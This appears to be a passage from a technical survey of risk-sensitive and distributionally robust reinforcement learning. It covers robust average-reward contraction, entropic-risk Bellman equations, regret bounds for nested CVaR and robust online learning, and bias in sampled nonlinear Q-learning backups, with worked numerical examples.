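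In the robust case, an adversary can remove overlap in a similar way. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) consider a fixed policy whose Markov chain is irreducible (every state can reach every other) and aperiodic (visits don't follow a fixed cycle) under every model in the ambiguity set. They conclude that a single robust backup shrinks the span by a fixed factor. However, they infer this from a proof that several steps together shrink the span, which doesn't imply that each step does.

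A chain with three states is a counterexample to the claim that every backup shrinks the span. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. If V = (0, 1, 0), one backup without rewards gives (1, 0, 0.5), whose span is still 1. Three backups always at least halve the span in this chain. The paper's sample bound grows as 1/ε² in the target accuracy ε and also contains the square of 1/(1 − contraction factor), so it is infinite if the contraction factor is 1.

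The argument survives with a different seminorm. For this chain, let P be the transition matrix and define

N(V) = max { span(V), 2^(1/3) span(PV), 2^(2/3) span(P²V) }

The seminorm N includes the span that will remain one and two steps later. Three steps at least halve the span, so each step multiplies N by at most 2^(−1/3), about 0.79.

A robust backup needs a single seminorm that works for many chains, because both the worst model and the best policy change with V. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) constructs one. It assumes that the nominal chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every deterministic policy. It also assumes that, over any L steps and under any sequence of such policies, the nominal process has probability at least ε_L of moving to a state drawn from one fixed distribution, wherever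 it started. A small chance of a random reset at each step would satisfy this second condition.

Their result also limits the size of the ambiguity set:

- **Contamination**, where the adversary replaces a fraction δ of each next-state distribution with anything it likes: any δ below 1 works. With ε_L = 0.1, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the contraction factor is at most 0.91.
- **Total variation**: the radius must be below ε_L/(2L), and also below a limit that depends on the nominal chain's smallest transition probabilities over several steps. With ε_L = 0.1 the radius must be below 0.05 for L = 1 and below 0.005 for L = 10.
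- **Wasserstein**: the limits are those for total variation multiplied by the smallest distance between two states.

The total-variation limits are so strict that a radius of 0.1, which made the two actions equal in the running example, would exceed them. The machine example also fails the irreducibility condition, since a policy that replaces good machines and keeps worn ones never changes the state. Ordinary value iteration still converges in that example, so the conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

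Xu and colleagues use the contraction to prove that the number of samples needed by Q-learning, which updates estimates of Q from sampled next states, grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes a simulator of the nominal model that can supply samples for every state and action in each round. The constants depend on how far the contraction factor is below 1, so a problem that mixes slowly may need many more samples for the same ε. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) reuses the seminorm for problems with constraints.

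Another way to handle long-run averages is to solve a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and multiply its values by 1 − γ. In the ordinary machine example, where the true average is 0.5, this gives 0.534 and 0.431 at γ = 0.9, and 0.503 and 0.493 at γ = 0.99. The error is at most (1 − γ) times the span of the relative values V, which is 1 here. The proof uses only monotonicity, translation invariance and ρ(0) = 0, so the bound also holds for robust and risk-averse backups whose average-reward equation has a solution. The proof starts from the guess g/(1−γ) + V, with V centred so that its largest absolute value is half its span. One discounted backup moves this guess by at most (1−γ) × span/2. By contraction, the true discounted values are then within span/2 of the guess, and so within one span of g/(1−γ).

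*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the average-reward problem to a discounted one and also reaches a 1/ε² rate. This reduction avoids designing a seminorm, but the discounted problem becomes harder as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound that identifies the span of the robust optimal relative values as the right measure of difficulty. It gives one algorithm that needs to know this span and another that doesn't. For general risk operators, Shen and colleagues give stability conditions, modelled on those for ordinary Markov chains, under which the average-risk equation has a solution.

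### Exponential utility without a discount

The long-run version of Howard and Matheson's problem maximises the entropic risk of the total reward per step. Its Bellman equation is multiplicative. With ψ(s) = exp(−βV(s)), it reads

exp(−βg) ψ(s) = min over a of { exp(−βr(s,a)) E[ψ(s')] }

Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives the average-reward equation above with entropic risk as ρ. For a fixed policy, exp(−βg) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries exp(−βr(s))P(s'|s), where r and P are the policy's rewards and transition probabilities. In the machine example at β = 1, the eigenvalue is about 0.650, so g is about 0.43, compared with an ordinary average reward of 0.5.

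The multiplicative form can also diverge. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the process ends with probability 0.5 after each step. The expected total reward is −2, and the entropic risk at β = 0.5 is −3.09. Each further step multiplies the term inside the expectation by exp(β) and halves its probability, so the expectation is finite only if exp(β)/2 is below 1. When β is at least log 2 (about 0.69), the entropic risk is minus infinity, although the process ends after two steps on average.

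Whether the backup contracts therefore depends on the policy as well as on β. Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, treats the expected exponential as a cost to minimise and calls such models semicontractive, because the backup contracts for some policies and not for others. He gives conditions under which the non-contractive policies cannot be optimal. Without these conditions, the optimal cost function may not solve Bellman's equation, and value iteration and policy iteration may fail to find an optimal policy. The best cost over contractive policies alone is then the largest solution of the equation, and several algorithms can compute it.

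The standard algorithm for the long-run problem is relative value iteration, which rescales the values after each backup so that they don't drift. Earlier proofs showed that several of its steps together contract in the span of log ψ. *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (Anugu, Pang and Sassone, 2026) proposes a variant that keeps a separate estimate of g and corrects it by a small step after each backup. It proves that each step contracts in a weighted sup norm, but only for values within a bounded range.

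A global result is hard to get because, in the dual form of entropic risk, an adversary reweights next states by exp(−βV). When values differ widely, the adversary puts almost all the probability on the worst state, and the overlap that lets averaging shrink differences almost disappears. If log ψ stays between −m and m, each reweighted probability is at least η exp(−2m), where η is the smallest positive transition probability. This is enough for a contraction, but the contraction can be very weak. With η = 0.1, m = 1 and every state able to reach a reference state in one step, the contraction factor in their construction is about 0.9999976.

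Their theorem shows that the algorithm converges geometrically if the chain is irreducible under every stationary policy, the correction steps are small enough, and the initial estimate of g is not too high. The long-run value of any fixed policy is a safe initial estimate. In the paper's experiments on a queue and on a graph, the algorithm sometimes failed to converge with large correction steps and was slow with small ones, so the paper uses large steps at first and reduces them near the solution. A variant that uses each updated value immediately did especially well on the queue when the agent was very sensitive to risk.

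## How errors grow across steps, and what exploration costs

With a known transition model, value iteration converges because a monotone, translation-invariant ρ never magnifies the largest error across states. This guarantee is not enough for a learner that collects its own data, because its estimates are poor in states it rarely reaches and the largest error is therefore hard to reduce. More data reduces the average error under P, but ρ can magnify that average many times because it shifts weight towards bad states.

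Suppose a learner in the running example knows the good state's value but believes the bad state is worth 1 instead of 0. Its average error under P is 0.1, and the ordinary backup has the same error. CVaR at level 0.2 gives the bad state a weight of 0.5, so the CVaR backup has an error of 0.5. This is below the largest error, 1, but five times the average.

### Errors in the values and errors in the model

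To find how far CVaR can magnify an average error, let q be the worst-case model for W in the dual representation. Then

CVaR(V) − CVaR(W) ≤ E_q[V] − E_q[W] ≤ E_q|V − W| ≤ (1/α) E_P|V − W|

The first inequality holds because q attains the minimum for W but is only one candidate for V. The last holds because the CVaR adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. Exchanging V and W gives

|CVaR(V) − CVaR(W)| ≤ (1/α) E_P|V − W|

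The factor 1/α is the average-norm Lipschitz constant of CVaR. It is 5 in the example above, where the bound holds with equality. The same argument works for any risk measure with a dual representation, since the penalty D(q) cancels, and the constant becomes the largest ratio q(s')/P(s') that the adversary ever uses. For entropic risk, this ratio is at most exp(βM) if all values lie between 0 and M.

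A learner can also have the right values but the wrong transition probabilities. If it estimates the risky action's chance of failure as 0.12 instead of 0.1, the expectation falls by only 0.2, but CVaR at 0.2 falls from 5 to 4. Liang and Luo bound this error by a constant times the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distribution functions of the next-state value, which is 0.02 here. The constant for CVaR is M/α, or 50 when M = 10 and α = 0.2, so the bound is 1, which again equals the actual error.

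The table gives both constants for next-state values between 0 and M. Liang and Luo state the average-norm constants in terms of the area between two cumulative distribution functions. This area never exceeds E_P|V − W| when V and W share a transition model.

| Measure | Average-norm constant (error in V) | Distributional constant (error in P) | Both constants at M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | M | 1 and 10 |
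| CVaR | 1/α | M/α | 5 and 50 for α = 0.2 |
| Entropic risk | exp(βM) | (exp(βM) − 1)/β | 7.4 and 32 for β = 0.2 |
| Distortion | largest slope of g | M × largest slope of g | 3 and 30 for g(p) = p³ |
| OCE | slope of u at −M | −u(−M) | 3 and 30 for an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.2 |

Value at risk has no finite constant of either kind because its g is discontinuous. A tiny change in the chance of failure can move value at risk from 10 to 0. The constants for entropic risk grow exponentially with M, and therefore with the number of steps left.

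The distributional constant multiplies the sampling error of a single step, while the average-norm constant multiplies the error inherited from later steps and so applies again at every step.

### Optimistic value iteration

Liang and Luo study a learner that plays K episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and known rewards between 0 and 1. They measure its regret, which is the sum over all episodes of the difference between the best policy's value and the value of the policy it played. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if regret grows like √K, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to K.

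Their main algorithm adapts UCBVI, a risk-neutral method that Azar and co-authors published in 2017. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities P̂ by the observed frequencies. It then works backwards from the last step with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ρ(V under P̂) + b(s,a)

b(s,a) = L∞ √(ι / 2N(s,a))

Here L∞ is the distributional constant, N(s,a) is the number of earlier visits to (s,a) at that step (counted as 1 if there were none), and ι is a logarithmic factor. The agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

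The bonus b is the distributional constant times the width of a confidence band. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the empirical cumulative distribution function from n samples stays within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one at every point simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. This width does not depend on the number of possible next states. Estimating the risky action's expectation to within 1 took 185 samples. The constant for CVaR at 0.2 is five times larger, so the same precision takes 25 times as many samples, about 4,600.

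The bonus b keeps the estimated values V at or above the true optimal values V⋆ with high probability. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the values are known. If V ≥ V⋆ at the next step, then ρ(V) ≥ ρ(V⋆) under the estimated model, because ρ is monotone. The confidence band guarantees that ρ(V⋆) is at most b lower under the estimated model than under the true one, so adding b makes up the difference. The learner therefore overestimates the value of actions it has seldom tried, which leads it to try them, and the excess shrinks as visits accumulate. This argument would fail for the plain mean-variance formula, which is not monotone.

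Because the estimates are optimistic, the regret of an episode is at most the gap between the estimated value V and the true value V^π of the policy played. At each step, this gap splits into three parts:

gap ≤ b + [ρ(V under P̂) − ρ(V under P)] + [ρ(V under P) − ρ(V^π under P)]

The middle part is model error. V depends on the same data as P̂, so the confidence band for a fixed function doesn't apply. Liang and Luo instead bound the error of the whole probability vector, which adds a factor of √S. For the last part, the average-norm constant L gives at most L × E_P[V − V^π]. The next state is a draw from P, so this expectation equals the gap at the next visited state plus noise that averages to zero. The recursion is therefore

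gap now ≤ model error now + L × (gap at the next step + noise)

For the expectation, L is 1 and the errors add up. For any larger L they compound. Summing over episodes gives a regret of order

Σ_h L∞,h × (L₁ × … × L_{h−1}) × S√(AK)

up to logarithms, where the subscripts give the step at which each constant applies.

Liang and Luo also give a variant that needs no bonus. It moves probability in the estimated model from the worst next states to the best one, up to the limit of a confidence region. The total-variation adversary does the opposite, moving probability from the best next states to the worst one.

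### Five steps at α = 0.05

At α = 0.05, the average-norm constant of CVaR is 20. The table shows how heavily the regret bound weights a model error at each step when H = 5. The last column uses the square root of the product of the constants, which a sharper analysis permits.

| Step | Risk-neutral | Distributional constant | Times the product of constants | Times its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
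| 1 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 1,200 | 268 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 16,000 | 800 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 160,000 | 1,789 |
| Sum | 10 | | 177,280 | 2,937 |

Liang and Luo tested their algorithms with these settings, five actions and 10,000 episodes, and ran each algorithm five times. From the starting state, four of the actions lead with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The fifth leads to a state with reward 0.4 with probability 0.999 and to the state with reward 0 otherwise. Both their algorithms had sublinear regret, and the variant without a bonus did better. The risk-neutral UCBVI and an algorithm designed for entropic risk both had linear regret.

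The four risky actions return 0.5 on average and the fifth returns 0.3996, so a risk-neutral learner settles on a risky action, and more data does not change this. Under CVaR at 0.05, the risky actions score 0 and the fifth scores 0.392. The experiment therefore shows that the two objectives favor different actions, not that UCBVI learns slowly.

The experiment also does not test the bound. Total regret over 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 50,000, and even ignoring its logarithmic factors, the bound stays above the largest possible regret until the agent has run more than 50 billion episodes. The problem is also easy to explore, because the agent makes the choice in the starting state, which it visits in every episode.

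*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves the bound with the square root. The proof follows the worst-case model q through the recursion instead of replacing it with a constant at each step. The ratio Λ = q/P can be as large as 1/α, but its average under P is 1, so the average of Λ² under P is at most 1/α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, only the square root of this average enters the regret. Liang and Luo's recursion in effect applies the full factor of 1/α at every step. In the example, the square root lowers the total weight by a factor of 60, and the bound becomes informative after roughly 15 million episodes.

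This proof needs a concave ρ with a dual form. Liang and Luo's recursion also covers non-concave distortion measures, and its constants can differ from step to step.

Compounding can also be an artefact of the proof. For entropic risk, the paper's bound contains a factor of exp(βH²/4). Fei and co-authors had removed such a factor in 2021 by working with the exponential of the Bellman equation. Without discounting, nested entropic risk equals the entropic risk of the total return. That return is at most H, so the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most exp(βH). Some exponential growth remains, since the paper proves a lower bound that grows like exp(βH/3).

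### Why rare bad states are expensive

For nested CVaR, the adversary really can multiply the probability of a run by 1/α at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare the probability of reaching a state under P with the probability of reaching it if every transition falls in the worst α fraction. The second is at most 1/α^(H−1) times the first. It is also at most 1/w times the first, where w is the smallest probability with which any policy that can reach a given state does so at a given step. Their upper bound on regret contains the square root of the smaller of these two numbers:

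regret ≤ min(1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1))) × (HS/α) √(HAK)

up to logarithms. At α = 0.05 and H = 5, the second number in the minimum is 400. If no reachable state has a visiting probability below 0.01, the factor is at most 10.

Du and colleagues also construct a problem in which no algorithm can avoid this loss. The agent moves along a chain of states with zero reward, and its action matters only in the last one. At each earlier state, it continues along the chain with probability μ, which is larger than α, and otherwise usually moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. In the last state, every action but one leads to a state with reward 0.2 with probability α and to one with reward 0.8 otherwise. The remaining action is best because it has a slightly smaller chance of leading to the 0.2 state.

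With α = 0.05, μ = 0.1 and four chain states, the agent continues along the chain from each of the first three states with probability 0.1. Continuing is the worst outcome, so it makes up the entire worst 5% of outcomes at each of these states. The nested CVaR of the whole problem therefore equals the value of the last chain state, as if the agent were certain to reach it, although it does so in only one episode in a thousand.

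A wrong action in the last state thus adds its full loss to the regret of every episode, although the learner reaches that state only once in a thousand episodes. Under the ordinary objective, the same mistake would add only a thousandth as much regret, which offsets the shortage of data. Detecting a loss of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits, or 1/(wΔ²) episodes. After K episodes, a loss of about 1/√(wK) can still go undetected, and over those episodes it adds up to √(K/w). The number of actions A, the horizon H and α add further factors, giving a full lower bound of order H√(AK/(αw)).

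A second problem gives a lower bound of order √(AK/α^(H−1)), so exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. The upper bound for general certainty equivalents is exponentially larger than the corresponding lower bound, which for CVaR grows only like H√(SAHK/α). Du and colleagues' construction shows that, for CVaR, the upper bound's dependence on α and H is close to correct.

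Exploration becomes easier again as α approaches 0 and ρ becomes the worst possible next value. The constants 1/α become infinite, but the learner only has to know which next states can occur, not their accurate probabilities. Du and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that uses the lowest estimated value among the next states seen so far. Missing a state can only make this estimate too high, so the algorithm is optimistic without a bonus. Its total regret stays bounded however many episodes it plays, although the bound is large when some transitions are rare.

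### What a simulator changes

Deng and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action on request. The learner draws N samples for every pair, builds the estimated model and runs CVaR value iteration on it. To find a policy within ε of the best from every state, it needs at most about

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ α² ε²)

samples, up to logarithms. The horizon enters only as a power of 1/(1−γ), and α as a square.

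The reason is that equal sampling makes the largest error small, so the sup-norm constant of 1 becomes useful. If e is the largest error in the values of a fixed policy, then e is at most γ times the model error of one step plus γe, which gives

e ≤ γ × (model error of one step) / (1−γ)

The errors add up across steps, with discounting, rather than multiplying. The risk level α enters only once, through the distributional constant M/α, where M = 1/(1−γ). Sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, so e is of order 1/((1−γ)²α√N), which gives the formula above.

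Deng and colleagues convert the bound of Du and colleagues to the same terms by treating 1/(1−γ) as the horizon. According to these upper bounds, at γ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a learner that has to explore needs 160,000 × S times as many samples as one with a simulator. The 160,000 is 20⁴, the product of the average-norm constants over four steps. In the chain problem, a simulator would return samples from the last state on request.

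With a simulator, risk aversion increases the number of samples needed only moderately. For CVaR at a fixed level α below γ, the number is 1/(1−γ) times the risk-neutral one, and a matching lower bound shows that this factor is necessary. If α is at least γ, CVaR needs no more samples than the expectation, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For small α, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about 1/α. A designer who can start training episodes in dangerous states should therefore do so, because the exponential number of samples comes from having to reach those states by chance.

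### Learning a robust policy by interaction

This difficulty is worse for robust learners. The agent acts in the nominal model, but its regret is the shortfall in its worst-case value over the ambiguity set. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, call this an information deficit, in which states that are rare in training become important in the worst case.

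Training under P gives no data about states that P never reaches, but the adversary can send the agent to them if the uncertainty set allows it, as an unrestricted total-variation ball does. Suppose such a state offers two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The adversary can send the agent there with probability ε, and the agent then has to guess which action is better, because no amount of training under P would show it.

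If the adversary must stay within the states that P can reach, the data eventually cover every state, but this may take a long time. For example, if a bad state has a nominal probability of 0.0001, CVaR at level 0.2 can raise it to 0.0005. With a radius of 0.1, a chi-square adversary can raise it to about 0.0033, a Kullback–Leibler adversary to about 0.023 and a total-variation adversary to about 0.1. The multiplier for CVaR never exceeds 1/α, but for the three balls it grows without limit as the state becomes rarer, so the balls have no average-norm constant that holds for every P.

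Early work on online robust learning avoided this problem by restricting the decision process. Liu and Xu (2024) assumed that there are fail states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. A total-variation adversary then does the most harm by moving probability into these states. He et al. prove that, under this assumption, no other state is more likely in the worst case than under P. States that are rare in training therefore remain rare, except for the fail states, where the choice of action doesn't matter.

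Lu and co-authors (2024) instead assumed that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. The dual formula for total variation contains the lowest value over all states, min V, which a learner cannot estimate if it has never visited the lowest-value state. Setting min V to zero means the learner doesn't have to estimate it. Both assumptions fit tasks where failure is final, such as a robot falling over. They fit less well when the agent can recover from a bad state, which is when it most needs to know what to do. They also don't help with Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets, whose adversaries raise the probability of every low-value state.

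He et al. replace these conditions with a number C, the supremal visitation ratio. C is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of the probability of reaching a state under the worst-case model to the probability of reaching it under P. Without robustness, C is 1. For nested CVaR, the two limits from Du et al., 1/α^(H−1) and 1/w, bound the same ratio.

Their algorithm is again optimistic value iteration, with the dual form of the robust backup and a separate bonus for each distance. Its regret grows as √(CK) for all three balls, ignoring other factors, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this dependence on C is optimal. The problems used to prove the lower bound contain a state that is exponentially rare under P but has constant probability under the worst-case transition model. With C = 2^(2A), every algorithm has regret of order 2^A √K on some problem. In a three-step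 test problem with ten actions, the learned policies fell further behind the best robust policy as C increased.

The regret bound for the Kullback–Leibler ball also requires a positive lower limit on every nonzero transition probability, and it grows as this limit shrinks. The soft, penalised version does not need this condition, but its bound has a factor of exp(βH), as the entropic constant in the earlier table would suggest.

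Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, drop the visitation ratio altogether. They argue that rarely visited states do not cause an information deficit under chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets. For a chi-square radius δ, they state a regret of order

√(H⁴(1+δ)SAK)

and a matching lower bound. This seems to conflict with the lower bound of He and colleagues, which also covers chi-square sets. For a single risky transition the two results agree. Raising a probability from a small p to one half takes a chi-square radius of about 1/(4p), so 1 + δ grows as fast as C.

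They no longer agree when risky transitions follow one another, because the ratios multiply but the radius enters the formula only once. Suppose the process continues with probability 1/4 at each of n steps, and otherwise moves to a state that pays 1. After n continuations the agent chooses between two actions, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0, without knowing which is which. A chi-square adversary with radius 3 can raise the continuation probability from 1/4 to 1 at every step, so the right choice has a robust value of 1 and the wrong one 0.

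In training, the agent faces this choice once in 4ⁿ episodes on average. After 4ⁿ/10 episodes, it has probably never faced the choice and can only guess. Its expected regret is then more than 4ⁿ/25 in at least one of the two versions of the problem. The stated bound, including its logarithms, grows only like 2ⁿ times a power of n. The regret exceeds this bound for long enough chains, so the chi-square theorem cannot hold in general. The lower-bound problem that Ghosh and colleagues use has only one random transition, so the compounding does not appear there.

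Their Kullback–Leibler bound avoids this conflict because it already contains a factor of exp(H²), which is about 7 × 10¹⁰ at H = 5. The algorithm may still perform well in practice. In two standard test problems, a gambling game and a walk across a slippery frozen lake, it had lower regret than UCBVI and needed fewer episodes than the algorithm of He and colleagues to reach a given accuracy.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, a later paper by the same team (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025), assumes that every model in the ambiguity set reaches only next states that P can reach. Ghosh, Atia and Wang note that without this condition, learning can take exponentially many samples. The condition alone does not rule this out, since the chain above satisfies it. In place of a visitation ratio, they use a "robust Bellman–Eluder dimension", which measures the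 complexity of the errors in the robust backup along the learner's own policies.

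## Estimating a nonlinear backup from samples

The algorithms in the previous section estimate the transition probabilities from counts and then apply ρ to the estimated model. Q-learning stores no model. After each observed transition, it moves Q(s,a) a small step towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + step × (r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))

The difference in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The standard convergence theory, which *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* surveys, assumes that the noisy sampled update equals the true backup on average. The obvious sampled update violates this assumption when ρ is nonlinear.

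### One sample removes the risk aversion

Applying ρ to each sampled next-state value, the obvious update, fails because the risk measure of a single value is that value. The worst fifth of one outcome is the outcome itself, its variance is zero, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball around a distribution with one possible outcome contains only that distribution. The target is therefore the ordinary one, and the learner converges to the risk-neutral value. In the running example, the risky action's targets average 9 at every risk level α, and more data only brings the estimate closer to 9. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem for a family of robust backups that includes the KL and chi-square balls.

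Contamination is an exception because its backup is linear in P. When the adversary controls a fraction δ of the probability, the worst case is (1−δ)E[V] + δ min V, and one sample is enough if the learner also tracks the lowest value of any state. However, the term δ min V is the same for every action, so in a problem that never ends the optimal policy is the ordinary one for the smaller discount factor γ(1−δ). The agent becomes more short-sighted without becoming more careful about particular risks. This may explain an experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which a contamination-based learner mostly behaved like a non-robust one and sometimes did worse.

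### The bias of a small batch

A learner with a simulator can compute the plug-in estimate by drawing several next states and applying ρ to their empirical distribution. The table shows the average of this estimate for the risky action.

| Samples | Average CVaR estimate at α = 0.2 (true value 5) | Average entropic estimate at β = 0.2 (true value 7.53) | Chance that one CVaR estimate exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
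| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.61 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 8.12 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5.42 | 7.86 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 7.56 | 0.01 |

With five or fewer samples, the lowest sample makes up at least a fifth of the data, so the CVaR estimate for the worst fifth is the minimum. It is 10 if no sample fails and 0 otherwise, so its mean over sets of n samples is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. With ten samples, the estimate is the average of the two lowest, which is 10 with probability 0.349, 5 with probability 0.387 and 0 otherwise.

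Every average in the table is too high, though for CVaR at 100 samples the excess is less than 0.001. The reason is clearest in the optimisation form of CVaR, which maximises an expectation over a threshold η. The plug-in estimate is the maximum of the sample average over η, so it is at least as high as the sample average at the true optimal η. That second average has an expected value equal to the true CVaR, so the expected value of the plug-in estimate is at least the true CVaR.

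The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The empirical distribution averages to P, and for fixed V, each optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is convex in the probabilities, as are the worst-case values over total-variation, KL, chi-square and Wasserstein balls. These operators are also concave in V, a separate property that makes them risk-averse. The bias is unsafe because it overestimates the value of actions whose failures are rare.

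For smooth measures the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it is about 3.4/n for the entropic estimate. CVaR has less bias here because its estimate is linear in the observed failure rate up to 0.2, and the observed rate seldom exceeds 0.2 with 100 samples. If the true failure rate were 0.2, at the kink, the bias would shrink only in proportion to 1/√n and would be about 0.8 at 100 samples.

A Q-learner that uses small batches converges to the wrong fixed point without showing any sign of trouble. This happens because the average plug-in estimate is itself a monotone and translation-invariant operator, which defines a valid risk-sensitive backup different from the intended one. With two samples and α = 0.2, that backup uses the distortion measure g(p) = p², which is the expected worst of two draws. If every backup overestimates ρ by b, the fixed point is too high by γb/(1−γ), which is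 9b at γ = 0.9.

The most direct way to reduce the bias is to use a larger batch. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) treats robust Q-learning as a biased version of the standard method. After k updates with n samples each, its error bound has terms of order 1/k, 1/n and 1/√(kn), and the 1/n term comes from the bias. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about 1/ε updates with about 1/ε samples each. The total of about 1/ε² samples is of the usual order, but the learner must draw a large batch from the same state and action before every update.

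### Batches of random size

A random batch size can remove the bias altogether at a small average cost. Liu and co-authors brought this technique, multilevel Monte Carlo, to robust Q-learning in 2022. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, repaired a flaw in it. For a next-state value, the estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a random level N, where level n has probability p_n = g(1−g)ⁿ.
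2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate on the whole batch, and subtract the average of the plug-in estimates on its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by p_N and add the value of the first sampled state.

Let B(n) be the average plug-in estimate from n samples. The difference at level n averages B(2^(n+1)) − B(2ⁿ), and dividing by p_n makes up for how rarely the level comes up. The estimator therefore averages

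B(1) + [B(2) − B(1)] + [B(4) − B(2)] + …

All terms cancel except the limit of B, which is the true value. For CVaR in the running example, the partial sums are 9, 8.1, 6.56, 5.74 and 5.24, approaching 5.

Each level doubles the batch, so the average batch size is finite only if the probabilities fall by more than half per level, which means g > 1/2. Liu and co-authors chose g below 1/2, so each update needs infinitely many samples on average. g must also stay below 3/4. When ρ is smooth, the squared difference shrinks about fourfold per level, and if the probabilities shrank that fast too, dividing by them would make the variance infinite. Wang and colleagues use g = 5/8, which takes five next states on average, and five rewards where the reward is also uncertain.

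The estimates are unbiased but can vary widely. For example, if the learner applies the recipe to CVaR with g = 5/8 and draws level 0, it might see one success and one failure. The CVaR estimate from the whole batch is then 0, and the estimates from the two halves average 5, so the correction is −5/0.625 = −8. If the failure came first, the final estimate is also −8, although no outcome is below 0.

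For KL balls of radius δ, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples is at most of order

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ε² p⁶ δ⁴)

where p is the smallest nonzero probability of any reward or next state. At p = 0.1, the factor 1/p⁶ alone is a million. The bound also grows without limit as δ shrinks, although the problem then turns into ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues think that both the δ⁴ and the power of the horizon come from their proof, and in a four-state test problem the error grew with the horizon as if the exponent were 4 instead of 5. The theorem also requires 1 − exp(−δ) to be at most p/2. At p = 0.1 this allows radii up to 0.051, just enough to cover the radius of 0.044 at which the risky and safe actions tie.

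In an inventory problem, the repaired method gave more accurate and less variable results than the 2022 version with the same number of samples. Both methods need a simulator, because an agent learning from a single run can't draw eight more transitions from the state it has just left.

### Learning the threshold alongside the values

For a fixed η, the optimisation form of CVaR is an ordinary expectation, which one sample estimates without bias. The learner can therefore store a threshold for each state and action and improve it as data arrive. With α = 0.2, each observed next-state value V(s') triggers two updates:

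η ← η + fast step × (1 − 5 if V(s') < η, otherwise 1)

Q ← Q + slow step × (r + γ(η − 5 max(η − V(s'), 0)) − Q)

In the running example, while η is between 0 and 10, a success raises it by one step and a failure lowers it by four. Failures are rare enough that η rises by half a step on average. Above 10, every sample lowers it, so it settles near 10. The term that replaces V(s') in the target is then 10 after a success and −40 after a failure, so its average is 5.

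The threshold must adapt faster than Q because the right η depends on the current values. Two-time-scale methods ensure this with step sizes that shrink at different rates. Any wrong η gives a lower average target than the best one, so a lagging threshold makes the value estimates too low, whereas a small batch makes them too high. The terms −40 and 10 are also noisier, with a standard deviation of 15 compared with 3 for the ordinary ones, so the same precision takes 25 times as many samples.

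Liang and colleagues extend the idea to a family of ambiguity sets for which a fixed threshold is not enough. For a chi-square ball, the dual contains the square root of an expected squared shortfall, which cannot be estimated by averaging the square roots of individual samples. Their algorithm therefore uses three time scales. The fastest tracks two moments of the shortfall below η, the middle one moves η along the gradient computed from these moments, and the slowest updates Q. The algorithm stores four numbers per state-action pair, whereas a transition model would store one for every possible next state.

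They prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 from a single run of experience, but they give no rate. They tested it on a small grid where wind pushes a robot in a random direction with probability 0.5 during training and up to 0.9 afterwards. The more robust policies stayed further from the water and took longer to reach the goal. These policies beat ordinary Q-learning in stronger wind and, more surprisingly, in the training wind too. The algorithm needed about as many samples as a model-based one, while the multilevel method stayed far from the correct value. But they tested the 2022 version of the multilevel method, whose average batch size is infinite, so the comparison is weak evidence about the repaired version.

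### A utility applied to the TD error

Utility-based shortfall needs neither batches nor a second variable. Its value is the m that solves E[u(X − m)] = 0, and a learner can find the root of an expectation from single samples by moving m a little in the direction of u(X − m). Shen and colleagues turn this into a one-line change to Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + step × u(r + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a))

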